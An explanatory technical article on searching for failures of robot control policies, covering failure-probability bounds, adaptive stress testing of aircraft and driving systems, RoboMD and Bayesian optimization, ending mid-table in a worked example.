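# Searching for robot policy failures: what it finds and what it can prove

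## What does it mean to search for a robot policy's failures instead of testing evenly?

A robot policy is a learned program that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. The most general kind in current use is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Research groups train VLA models such as OpenVLA, π0 and GR00T N1.6 on large collections of robot demonstrations. These models can carry out many tasks with many objects, but they can also fail after a small change to the scene, such as a moved lamp or a table of a different colour.

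Developers find out where a policy fails mostly by running it. Mathematical proof works for small neural networks, but Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that networks with millions of weights are generally too large for it. That leaves black-box testing, in which the tester feeds the system inputs and watches what it does. The tester can choose those inputs in two ways. Even coverage spreads the trials evenly over the situations the robot may meet, whatever earlier trials showed. Falsification uses an algorithm that steers towards situations where the system breaks a stated requirement, based on earlier results. Engineers developed falsification for aircraft, cars and other control systems, and several groups have since applied it to VLA models.

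### A robot arm and a mug

A scenario is one complete test condition. For a robot arm on a kitchen table, controlled by a VLA model with a camera overhead and told to pick up a mug, a scenario specifies which mug is used, where it stands, which way its handle points, what else is on the table, where the lamp and camera are, whether anything bumps the table during the run, and the exact wording of the instruction. The scenario space is the set of all scenarios that a test campaign could run.

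These spaces get large quickly. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varies only object positions, the camera, the light source and some colours in simulated tabletop tasks, yet it needs 25 continuous numbers to describe a scene. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller space for a simulated pick-up task, varying only which of seven objects (such as a can, a carrot or a sponge) is used, its position within a rectangle of the desk, and its orientation.

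A rollout is one run of the policy in one scenario. The camera takes an image, the model outputs a short stretch of movement, the motors carry it out, and the next image shows the result. A mistake can change what the policy sees next. If the gripper nudges the mug on its first approach, the policy must continue from a scene that no tester set up.

A success checker, which may be a rule, a program, a model or a person, then decides whether the rollout succeeded. For the mug, suppose the rule is that the gripper must hold it at least 10 cm above the table for three seconds, within a minute of the start. Published rules are similar. In *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026) count a door or drawer as open only if the robot moves it by 10 cm. The protocol in *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation*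 (2026) records a failure when the robot stays stuck on one stage for 30 seconds.

The rule for what counts as a failure can change the result completely. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note for a mug task much like this one that a closed gripper does not prove a secure grip. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026) includes an episode in which a robot agent's own completion check accepted a result that the official check rejected. A rule that covers only the task also misses harm, such as the arm sweeping a glass onto the floor before lifting the mug. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, therefore count an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget. One of their policies, for a simulated walking robot, failed the task in about 1.5% of 10,000 episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%.

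### One scenario, two outcomes

A policy that lifted a mug a minute ago may now drop it, even with the mug back on the same spot under the same lamp. Some of the variation is physical, such as the mug standing a millimetre to the left or grease on the gripper's pads. Some can come from the policy. Some of the VLA models in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) always give the same action for the same input, while others use flow matching or diffusion, which generate a movement by refining random noise and so may produce a different one on each run.

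A policy therefore has a failure chance in each scenario x, rather than a yes-or-no result. This chance, f(x), is the share of rollouts that would fail if the tester could repeat x forever. Zhao and colleagues define the failure rate of a simulated scene in this way, as an expected value, and estimate it from four rollouts. The estimate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. If the true failure chance is 20%, all four rollouts succeed about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), which gives an estimated failure rate of 0%.

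More repeats sharpen the figure for one scene but reveal nothing about the next one. Gläßer and colleagues measured the trade-off. They generated random shelf layouts, rebuilt them in two laboratories and ran 568 trials in which two robots opened doors and drawers. The variance of a robot's average success rate then comes to

(σ² + B/J) / K

where K is the number of layouts, J the number of attempts at each task, B the luck of single attempts and σ² the spread in difficulty between layouts. Raising J shrinks only the term B/J, while raising K shrinks everything. The spread was large in practice: one of the robots, Boston Dynamics' Spot, averaged 65% on drawers in one random subset of layouts and 100% in another.

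### Spreading tests and steering them

There are three common ways to spread tests evenly. Random sampling draws each scenario independently, with every part of the space equally likely. A grid tests every combination of a few values of each parameter. Latin hypercube sampling divides each parameter's range into as many equal bands as there are tests, then places the tests so that each band contains exactly one.

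With 20 tests and three parameters (handle angle, lamp height and camera tilt), a Latin hypercube divides each parameter's range into 20 bands and tests each band once, so it covers only 20 of the 8,000 combinations of bands. A grid covers every combination of its chosen values, but the number of tests grows quickly. Two values for each of the 25 numbers in Zhao and colleagues' scenes would take more than 33 million scenes. Laboratories usually test a few chosen variations instead. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* evaluates most tasks with 20 rollouts, four for each of five object placements.

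The star discrepancy, one of the coverage measures that Corso and colleagues describe, measures how evenly tests cover a space. It is the largest difference, over all regions of the space, between the share of the tests that fall in a region and the share of the volume that the region takes up. It approaches zero as the tests become more evenly spread.

A falsification algorithm deliberately tests unevenly to find failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this with verification, which covers a system's possible behaviour exhaustively. Falsification scales to much larger systems, but it generally cannot prove that failures are absent.

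To choose where to test next, the algorithm needs more than a list of passes and fails. Many methods use a robustness score, which measures by how much a rollout met or broke the requirement and is negative when it broke it. For the mug, the score could be the height at which the gripper held it for three seconds, minus 10 cm. A lift to 25 cm scores +15, a lift to 10.5 cm scores +0.5 and a lift to 7 cm scores −3. The first two rollouts both succeed, but the second came closer to failing, so it is a better place to look next. Where only passes and fails are available, the algorithm can use the failure rate over repeated rollouts, as in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, or a statistical model that predicts which untried scenes will fail, as in those of Kanwal and colleagues.

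### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues distinguish three aims in searching for failures. One is falsification in the strict sense, which means finding any scenario in which the system breaks its requirement. In the mug example, finding one case where the robot drops a steel mug under a low lamp is enough.

Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability in the robot's real surroundings. Probability matters because, as Lee and colleagues explain, an unconstrained search can almost always reach a failure, for example by having an oncoming car swerve into the lane at the last moment. In a kitchen, the search could have a person snatch the mug away mid-grasp. The developer learns little from that failure because it would defeat any policy, whereas a failure that happens whenever the handle points at the wall is worth fixing.

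Failure probability estimation asks how often the policy will fail in use. The answer depends on the operational distribution, which states how often each scenario occurs in real use. Write w(x) for the share of real use that scenario x makes up, so that all the shares add up to 1. The failure probability is then

P = Σ w(x) · f(x)

with the sum running over all scenarios (an integral, if the parameters are continuous). In the version that Corso and colleagues give, a plain 1 or 0 stands in place of f(x), because in their set-up the disturbance settles the outcome. A policy with luck of its own needs the failure chance. The most likely failure is then the scenario with the largest product w(x) · f(x). Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, argue that the third task delivers the other two along the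 way, since estimating P well means learning where the failures lie and how likely each one is.

Testing evenly gives equal areas equal weight, but a robot in real use may encounter some areas more often than others. Suppose that a strip along the front edge takes up 10% of the area where the mug can stand, and that the policy fails there 30% of the time and elsewhere 2% of the time. Testing evenly over the table gives a failure rate of 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 4.8%. The same policy would fail 13.2% of the time in a household that leaves the mug at the front edge on 40% of occasions, and 2.3% of the time in one that leaves it there on 1% of occasions.

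Moss and colleagues separate the two kinds of share for this reason. They test a runway-detecting neural network across a range of approach angles and distances to the runway, and weight each failure by a separate model of how likely that approach is. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) likewise defines a robot policy's performance as its mean over a distribution of real environments. Gläßer and colleagues instead treat every shelf layout as equally likely, so their score measures performance on the benchmark, not in real homes. The weights can come from data or expert judgement, but there is little data for a new household robot. Tests chosen by a search are neither spread evenly nor matched to real-world likelihood, so the results need reweighting before their failure rate can estimate either kind of share.

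### What a clean record proves

Suppose that the arm picks up the mug in 20 rollouts out of 20, and that the tester drew each scenario independently from the operational distribution. Each test then fails with probability P, and n tests in a row succeed with probability (1 − P)ⁿ. Ask which value of P would have made a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − P)ⁿ = 0.05, so P = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any policy with a higher failure probability would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time, so the tester can be 95% confident that P is below this value. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which gives the approximation 3/n.

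After 20 clean tests the bound is 13.9%, and after 50 it is 5.8%. A perfect score in 20 tests is therefore compatible with a robot that drops one mug in eight. Other methods give higher bounds. A two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end, gives 16.8% after 20 clean tests. Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that Corso and colleagues give for the same situation, gives 19.2% after 50. GS and colleagues calculate that 45 clean episodes are enough to show a failure probability of at most 5% with 90% confidence, and that a single failure raises the number needed to 77. At 95% confidence, 59 clean episodes are needed.

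The bound holds only for the distribution that the tests came from. Twenty rollouts without a failure over five fixed mug positions support it for those five positions, equally weighted, but not for the rest of the table. The bound also doesn't apply to tests that an algorithm picked based on earlier results, because those are not independent draws from real use.

### A failure region that fills 0.1% of the space

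The same equation also gives the number of evenly spread tests needed to find a small weakness. A failure region is a connected part of the scenario space in which the policy fails often. Suppose the policy drops the mug whenever the handle points away from the arm, the lamp stands low and the camera tilts down, and each of these conditions covers a tenth of its range. That region fills 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of the space. A uniform random test misses it with probability 0.999, so n tests all miss it with probability 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n reaches ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, which rounds up to 2,995 tests.

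| Uniform random tests | Chance of at least one test in the region | Upper bound on the failure probability if all tests succeed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| 300 | 25.9% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 95.0% | 0.1% |

The bound in the last column applies to a robot that meets every part of the space equally often. If the policy fails in only half of its rollouts inside the region, it takes 5,990 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Most teams can't run this many tests on hardware. Gläßer and colleagues report that one experimenter ran about 150 trials with the Spot robot in three days. At that pace, testing one version of one policy 2,995 times would take about 60 days.

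A grid can do better in this case. Ten values for each of the three parameters make 1,000 scenes, and one of them lands in the region. But the result depends on the region's shape. If the policy instead failed in a slice covering 0.1% of the range of lamp heights, whatever the values of the other two parameters, the same grid would include only ten lamp heights and would almost certainly miss the slice.

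A small region can still come up often in use. If a kitchen's lamp and camera are mounted in the bad positions, the robot enters the region whenever the handle points the wrong way. That happens in one attempt in ten if all handle directions are equally common there.

Searching can help because failures of VLA models are often sparse and clustered, according to Kanwal and colleagues, so one failure or near miss is a clue to where others lie. Finding a first failure doesn't always require a search. In the same experiments, GR00T N1.6 succeeded in only 64.4% of pick-up scenes under baseline sampling, so roughly one test in three failed. For a model like that, a search is useful for finding different kinds of failure, and the small failure regions that remain once developers have fixed the common ones. To find a small region efficiently, a search needs the policy's performance to worsen near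 it. If the mug slips a little lower in the gripper as the lamp comes down, an algorithm can use a robustness score to find the region in far fewer than 2,995 tests. If the policy works perfectly right up to the region's edge, the algorithm gets no sign of the region until a test lands inside it by luck.

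## How does adaptive stress testing find likely failures?

Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a method for finding the most likely way a system can fail. It suits failures that build up during a run, for example when someone nudges the table as the gripper closes on the mug and nudges it again as the arm lifts. A second agent, the adversary, controls such disturbances in a simulator and learns by trial and error which sequences make the system fail. Lee and colleagues used AST to test a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and others have since applied it to self-driving cars and ships.

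### The adversary and its reward

At each short time step of a run, the adversary picks a disturbance, such as a push on the table or an error in a sensor reading. The simulator applies it, lets the tested system react, and returns how likely the disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred. If the run ends without a failure, the simulator can also return a miss distance, which measures how close the run came to failing. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which trains an agent to increase its total reward, then adjusts the adversary's choices.

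Adaptive stress testing is a form of black-box testing. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) require only three functions from the simulator: one to reset it, one to advance it by a step, and one to report whether the run has ended.

Write x_t for the disturbance at step t, s_t for the state of the simulator at that moment, and p(x_t | s_t) for the probability of that disturbance in that state. The probabilities come from expert knowledge or recorded data. The adversary looks for the disturbances that

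maximize p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T−1 | s_T−1), provided that the run ends in a failure at step T

Adaptive stress testing is most-likely failure analysis. It calculates a scenario's probability by multiplying the probabilities of the disturbances at each step, which assumes that disturbances at different steps are independent of each other once the state is known.

Reinforcement learning maximizes a sum of rewards, so Lee and colleagues turn the product into a sum. Their reward has three terms:

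- At every step before the end, the adversary earns log p(x_t | s_t). This is close to zero for a likely disturbance and strongly negative for an unlikely one.
- If the run ends in a failure, it earns a fixed bonus, R.
- If the run ends without a failure, it loses the miss distance, d.

A failing run therefore earns R plus the sum of the logarithms, and a sum of logarithms equals the logarithm of the product. R is the same for every failure, however severe, and a larger product has a larger logarithm, so the failing run with the highest total reward is also the most probable one. Once the adversary has found a failure, it can increase its reward only by finding a more probable one.

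### Two ways to drop a mug

Suppose a mug run has four steps: reach, close the gripper, lift and hold. At each step the table stays still with probability 90%, gets a light bump with probability 9.5% and gets a hard bump with probability 0.5%. The policy drops the mug if the table gets a hard bump during closing, or if it gets a light bump during closing and another during lifting. If nothing bumps the table, the policy lifts the mug to 10.5 cm, which gives a miss distance of 0.5.

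| Run | Probability | Sum of logarithms | Total with R = 0 | Total with R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hard bump, mug dropped | 0.9³ × 0.005 = 0.36% | −5.61 | −5.61 | 94.39 |
| Two light bumps, mug dropped | 0.9² × 0.095² = 0.73% | −4.92 | −4.92 | 95.08 |
| No bumps, mug held | 0.9⁴ = 65.6% | −0.42 | −0.92 | −0.92 |

With no bonus, the undisturbed run scores highest, so the adversary would learn not to bump the table. A bonus of 100 makes both failures score far higher than that run. Of the two, the adversary would choose the two light bumps, which together are twice as likely as the single hard one.

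Which failure is likeliest depends on the disturbance model. If light bumps have a probability of 9% and hard bumps 1%, the failure caused by a hard bump becomes likelier, at 0.73% against 0.66%. To decide which weakness to fix first, a developer would need to know, to within half a percentage point, how often people bump kitchen tables.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any single failure. It doesn't bound the total probability of failure. In the first version of the example, no failure is likelier than 0.73%, but the two together have a probability of 1.1%, and a policy with thousands of unlikely failures could fail often. Even the bound on single failures is wrong if the search settles on a local optimum, a failure that no small change makes more likely although a likelier one exists elsewhere.

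### Aircraft on a collision course

Lee and colleagues tested ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or hold. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied prototypes as compiled programs with a hidden internal state, so the adversary could not see the full situation before choosing a disturbance. Instead it chose seeds, the numbers that initialize the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the adversary can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there.

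To choose the seeds, Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that grows a tree of possible runs with a seed at each branch. Each iteration follows the tree downwards, adds a new branch, plays out the rest of the encounter with random seeds, and uses the rewards to update the value of every branch it passed through. At each fork it usually takes the branch with the largest value of

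Q + c · √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average reward earned through that branch, N the number of visits to the fork, n the number of times the algorithm has tried the branch, and c a constant. The second part is large for branches with few tries, which stops the search from settling too early.

The disturbances were the pilots' manoeuvres, and their probabilities came from a statistical model of US radar records. The simulated pilots obeyed a first instruction after five seconds. Lee and colleagues counted a near mid-air collision when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They ran 2,000 iterations of the search from each of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and found a near-collision from 18 of them. With three aircraft, they found near-collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. Random sampling with the same computing time as the tree search found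 none in the two-aircraft encounters. For the other 82 two-aircraft positions, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the search had missed a near-collision or none was possible.

Many of the near-collisions were unlikely. In some, a pilot briefly flew against the instruction, and in others a pilot flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues judged the sudden manoeuvres to be even rarer in reality than in their model, which left out the early traffic alerts that real pilots receive. One encounter had a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, a figure that can be used to rank encounters but is not the chance that one will happen.

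The most useful result came from the three-aircraft tests. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and got the same vertical instruction, so they gained no height separation. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it, which is good evidence that the search finds real design flaws.

### Failures of one version but not the other

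Lee and colleagues built differential adaptive stress testing to find cases where a new version of a system fails but the old one works. It runs the new system and the baseline in two parallel simulators with the same seeds. The adversary gains the bonus R when the new system fails and loses R when the baseline fails. It also loses points when the new system's miss distance is large and gains points when the baseline's is. The log-probabilities of both runs count towards the total.

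Researchers compared ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS, by searching 2,700 starting positions and keeping the ten best runs from each. The search found 28 runs, from 10 starting positions, in which ACAS X had a near-collision and TCAS did not. A search for the reverse found 39 runs, from 22 positions, in which only TCAS had a near-collision. The failures showed that ACAS X's tendency to alert later, which reduces unnecessary alarms, sometimes leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. These counts do not measure relative safety, because the search selects which runs to simulate. In separate studies that compared the systems on very large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X cut the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54%.

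The same method could look for scenes in which an updated robot policy drops a mug that the previous version held. If the policy uses random noise, the tester has to choose whether the adversary's seeds also control that noise. If they do, the adversary can make the new policy fail by picking unlucky noise. If they don't, the same disturbances can end differently on each run, and a difference between the versions may be chance.

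### Tree search and neural networks

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to driving. A simulated car approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour, and the adversary controls the pedestrians' acceleration and the amount of noise in the car's measurements of them. The paper compares tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network takes in the current situation and outputs a range of disturbances to draw from. The network can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones, whereas the tree search treats each seed as unrelated to the others.

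| Scenario | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting 2 m from the lane centre | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, starting 4 m away | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

A reward closer to zero means a likelier collision by the study's measure, so the neural network did better than tree search in all three scenarios. Its advantage in speed is less clear. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues report that it needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search did, which is true of the first and third scenarios, but the figure for the second is 43%. They also multiplied the average step count for tree search by 100 to reflect the repeated runs needed for confidence in the result. A single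 tree search in the second scenario found a collision after about 18,500 steps on average.

The reward in this study only approximates likelihood, so the path with the best reward is not always the most probable one. At each step, the adversary receives a penalty of log(1 + M), where M is the number of standard deviations between the disturbance and the expected one. Under the study's own bell-curve model of pedestrians, the log-probability falls by M²/2 instead. One push of four standard deviations lowers the log-probability by 8, while four pushes of one standard deviation each lower it by 2 in total, so the four small pushes are far likelier. But the study's penalty is about 1.6 for the single push and 2.8 for the four small ones, so the adversary favors the single push.

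In two of the three scenarios, the pedestrian caused the collisions by walking into the car's path, so the developers learned nothing from them about how to improve the car. Only the second scenario exposed a fault in the driving program, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped onto the road. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues suggest counting only the collisions for which the car is responsible, but that requires a formal definition of blame.

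Another remedy is to restrict what the adversary can do. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) test a ship's collision-avoidance system against several other ships in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. In earlier work on ships, the adversary steered the other ships at every time step, and they sometimes chased the tested ship in ways no real crew would. Here the adversary only sets waypoints, and each must bring its ship closer to its destination. The simulator hides part of its state, so the adversary uses a neural network with a memory of earlier observations. The trained adversary remained useful in different traffic situations and against another version of the collision-avoidance system.

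### When nothing points towards a failure

In the first crosswalk study, the adversary lost extra points when the pedestrian ended the run far from the car. This penalty helped the adversary learn which way to move. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) studies the problem without this penalty, where the adversary receives no sign of progress until it causes a failure. The reward for likely disturbances can lead the adversary away from failures, because a well-built system fails only after a series of unlikely ones. A mug test scored only as pass or fail at the end has the same problem.

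Adaptive stress testing has borrowed Go-Explore, an algorithm that set records on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player must complete long sequences of actions before scoring. Go-Explore keeps an archive of points that earlier runs reached. It begins each new run by picking one of these points, favouring those that look promising or that it has rarely visited. It then returns there by repeating the same actions and explores onwards at random, so the adversary doesn't have to rediscover the early steps of a failure each time.

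Koren and Kochenderfer gave three algorithms 100 training iterations each on three versions of the crosswalk:

| Version | Deep learning | Tree search | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: distance hint, pedestrian 4 m away, 50 steps | Found failures, the likeliest of the three | Found failures | Found failures, the least likely of the three |
| Medium: no hint, pedestrian 6 m away, 50 steps | Found none | Found failures, likelier than Go-Explore's | Found failures |
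| Hard: as medium, but 100 shorter steps | Found none | Found none | Found failures |

The most sophisticated learner was the first to stop finding failures when the hint was removed, and the tree search stopped finding them when the time step was made finer. So when AST finds no failures, it may be only because the reward gave the adversary too little guidance.

### From a cheap simulator to an accurate one

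Go-Explore's second phase uses the backward algorithm to improve a failure found in the first phase. Training starts a few steps before the end of the known failure, where the adversary has only a little left to learn. Each time the adversary succeeds, the starting point moves further back, until it can cause the failure from the beginning. Koren and Kochenderfer found that this training made the failures found by all three algorithms more likely.

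The backward algorithm can also start from a failure found in a different simulator. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing and the Backward Algorithm*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first ran the search in a fast simulator, then used the failure it found as the starting example in a more accurate one. If the adversary cannot reproduce the failure from five starting points in a row, the method rejects it as a product of the fast simulator's errors.

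| What the cheap simulator simplified | Steps in the cheap simulator | Accurate steps, guided by the cheap failure | Accurate steps, starting from nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| Values rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| No filter on the car's noisy measurements | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| Simple sensor noise instead of a simulated laser scanner | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

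The method saved the most steps where the accurate simulator was most complex. The team also connected it to DriveSim, NVIDIA's detailed driving simulator, and found a failure in 4,060 steps over ten hours. Reusing the neural network trained in the less accurate simulator reduced the steps further in the first three cases, to as few as 2,750. In other experiments, however, a reused network found no failure where one trained from scratch did.

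All of these tests used the same crosswalk and the same simple driving program, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would work on a large learned policy. Starting from failures found in a less accurate simulator also steers the search away from failures that exist only in the accurate one, so Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer warn against using the method to estimate the total probability of failure. Even a failure found in the best simulator may not happen on a physical robot.

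### RoboMD

All these searches run the tested system many thousands of times. *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2026) applies reinforcement-learning search to robot manipulation policies and avoids most of those runs by training its adversary on predicted outcomes.

The researchers first collect a limited set of rollouts with changes they expect to cause failures, such as a different table colour, object size or lighting, and label each rollout a success or a failure. One neural network processes the camera image and another processes a short text about the change. A further layer combines the two into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that represents the rollout as a point in an abstract space. Training moves points with the same outcome closer together and points with different outcomes farther apart, so that failures form clusters.

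The adversary then moves through this space. At each step it proposes a point, and the algorithm finds the labelled rollout whose embedding lies nearest to it and takes over that rollout's outcome. The reward is

K_f / (D + 1) − 5r if the nearest rollout failed, and −K_s / (H · (D + 1)) if it succeeded

where K_f and K_s are constants, D grows with the distance from the labelled rollouts, r counts how often the adversary has just repeated the same choice, and H is the maximum length of the search. The adversary earns most for proposals close to a known failure, and the repeat penalty stops it from choosing the same one forever.

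The robot doesn't move during this training, so the failures that the map of weaknesses adds to the labelled ones are predictions that nobody has observed. Suppose a robot failed with a black mug under a low lamp and succeeded with a white one. If a proposed dark blue mug is nearest to the black one in the embedding, the algorithm counts it as a failure, even if the policy would succeed. A small failure region surrounded by labelled successes would never appear on the map. The embedding serves as a surrogate model, a quick substitute for real tests, and it misses the kinds of failure that the people who chose the labelled rollouts overlooked.

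RoboMD also leaves out the part of adaptive stress testing that steers the search toward likely failures. It has no model of how often each condition occurs in real use, and its reward only discourages the adversary from straying far from the labelled data. Sagar and colleagues use "failure likelihood" to mean how strongly the trained adversary favours a change. This measure can rank conditions by how much trouble they cause, but a robot may rarely meet the top-ranked condition.

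The ranking test used 500 pairs of rollouts, each with one success and one failure, so guessing would be right half the time. The best adversary, trained with proximal policy optimization, ranked 80.7% of the pairs correctly on average over three simulated tasks. Adversaries trained with two other reinforcement learning algorithms reached 75.0% and 52.2%. The best general-purpose vision-language model in the comparison, GPT-4o with five worked examples, reached 54.3%, but it dates from 2024 and much stronger models have appeared since. A harder test used 21 variations that were absent from training, and accuracy over them ranged from 61% to 80%, depending on the task and the policy.

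Sagar and colleagues also used the results to repair a policy. They started with a policy for lifting a cube in simulation, which had an accuracy of 67.9%, and trained it further on different selections of failure data:

| Extra training data | Size | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.9% |
| Three failure types | 1.29 GB | 75.4% |
| Six failure types | 2.58 GB | 64.8% |
| All known failures | 9.00 GB | 85.5% |
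| Failures selected by RoboMD | 1.29 GB | 92.8% |

Training on the failures RoboMD selected gave accuracy 7 percentage points higher than training on the full set, with a seventh of the data. It was also 17 points higher than training on an equally large set of three failure types. This is the best evidence that the predictions are useful, since choosing the wrong failures would have wasted the extra training. However, the table gives one figure per selection, with no spread over repeated training runs. Accuracy fell from 81.3% with five failure types to 64.8% with six, so results can vary by more than the 7-point gain over the full set.

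## How does Bayesian optimization choose the next test?

Adaptive stress testing can take millions of simulator steps. Bayesian optimization is a search method for tests that are too slow or expensive for that. After each test, it fits a statistical model to all the scores so far and uses the model to choose the next scenario. It sets conditions such as the height of the lamp or the position of the mug before the run starts, and looks for the ones that give the lowest robustness score.

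### From a requirement to a score

Engineers often write requirements for control systems in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A safety rule for the mug task could be: always, the distance from the gripper to the nearest hand is more than 5 cm. Akazaki, Kumazawa and Hasuo (2017), in *Causality-Aided Falsification*, set out the standard rules for turning such a formula into a number:

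- A comparison scores its margin, here the distance minus 5.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the lowest score among its parts, and "or" takes the highest.
- "Always" takes the lowest score over time, and "eventually" takes the highest.

Suppose a sensor measures the distance to the hand once a second in two rollouts:

| | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
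| Rollout A | 30 cm | 18 cm | 9 cm | 7 cm | 15 cm | 7 − 5 = +2 |
| Rollout B | 30 cm | 16 cm | 6 cm | 4 cm | 11 cm | 4 − 5 = −1 |

Rollout A meets the requirement by 2 cm and rollout B breaks it by 1 cm, because only the worst moment of each run counts. The lifting score from the first section follows from the same rules. It takes the lowest height in each three-second stretch, finds the highest of these values over the whole run, and subtracts 10 cm.

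When the parts of a requirement have different units, the choice of units can change which part sets the score. Suppose the gripper must stay at least 5 cm from any hand and press on the mug with less than 40 newtons. In one rollout the hand stays 25 cm away, but the force reaches 38 newtons. If the program measures distance in metres, the margins are 0.20 and 2, and the score is the smaller one, 0.20. The score then reflects only the hand, although the force is much closer to its limit. In centimetres the margins are 20 and 2, so the score is 2 and reflects the force.

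Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem. One of their examples requires a car to go faster than 20 km/h whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute. The engine margin can be in the thousands and the speed margin only in the tens, so one can completely mask the other. Dividing each margin by its limit helps, but Akazaki and colleagues note that choosing the right scales takes expert knowledge. Zhang and colleagues avoid combining the margins. Their algorithm instead tries to break one part of the requirement at a time, favouring the part whose margin has fallen most relative to its own earlier values. Changing the units made almost no difference to its results.

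### The surrogate model

The usual surrogate model is a Gaussian process. For any untried scenario it gives a predicted score and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. It assumes that similar scenarios have similar scores, and a function called the kernel measures the similarity. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = v · exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²)

where v is the variance of the scores before any test, and ℓ, the length scale, sets how far apart two scenarios must be before their scores become nearly unrelated. The prediction for an untried scenario x is then

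μ(x) = m + kᵀ (K + νI)⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = v − kᵀ (K + νI)⁻¹ k

Here m is the score the tester expects before any test, and y lists the scores so far. The vector k lists the similarities between x and the tested scenarios, and the matrix K holds the similarities among the tested scenarios. The variance between repeated runs of one scenario is ν, and I is the identity matrix. The first formula amounts to a weighted average in which the nearest tests usually count most. The second gives low uncertainty near tested scenarios and high uncertainty far from them.

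### One round by hand

Suppose the tester varies only the lamp height, between 20 and 100 cm. The mug's score was +3 with the lamp at 40 cm and +9 at 80 cm. Suppose also that m = 6, the standard deviation before any test is 4 (so v = 16), ℓ = 20 cm, and repeated runs at the same height give the same score.

The similarity between the two tested heights is exp(−2), or 0.14, as a share of v. The first score is 3 below the expected 6 and the second is 3 above it, and solving the equations gives them weights of −3.47 and +3.47. A lamp at 20 cm has a similarity of 0.61 to the first test and 0.01 to the second, so its predicted score is 6 − 0.61 × 3.47 + 0.01 × 3.47, or 3.9.

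The search then needs a rule for choosing between a scenario with a low prediction and one with high uncertainty. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a new test would beat the lowest score so far, counting zero if it doesn't:

EI(x) = (y_best − μ) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), where z = (y_best − μ) / σ

Here y_best is the lowest score so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is the height of the bell curve. *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) uses the same rule with the signs reversed, because it looks for the controller that gives a damaged soft robot the highest reward. At each step it calculates the expected improvement for 2,048 candidates, half of them spread over the whole space and half close to the best controller so far. These calculations take little time because the robot doesn't move.

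Four candidates for the lamp give the following values:

| Lamp height | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | Predicted chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 3.9 | 3.2 | 0.85 | 10.7% |
| 35 cm | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.43 | 0.1% |
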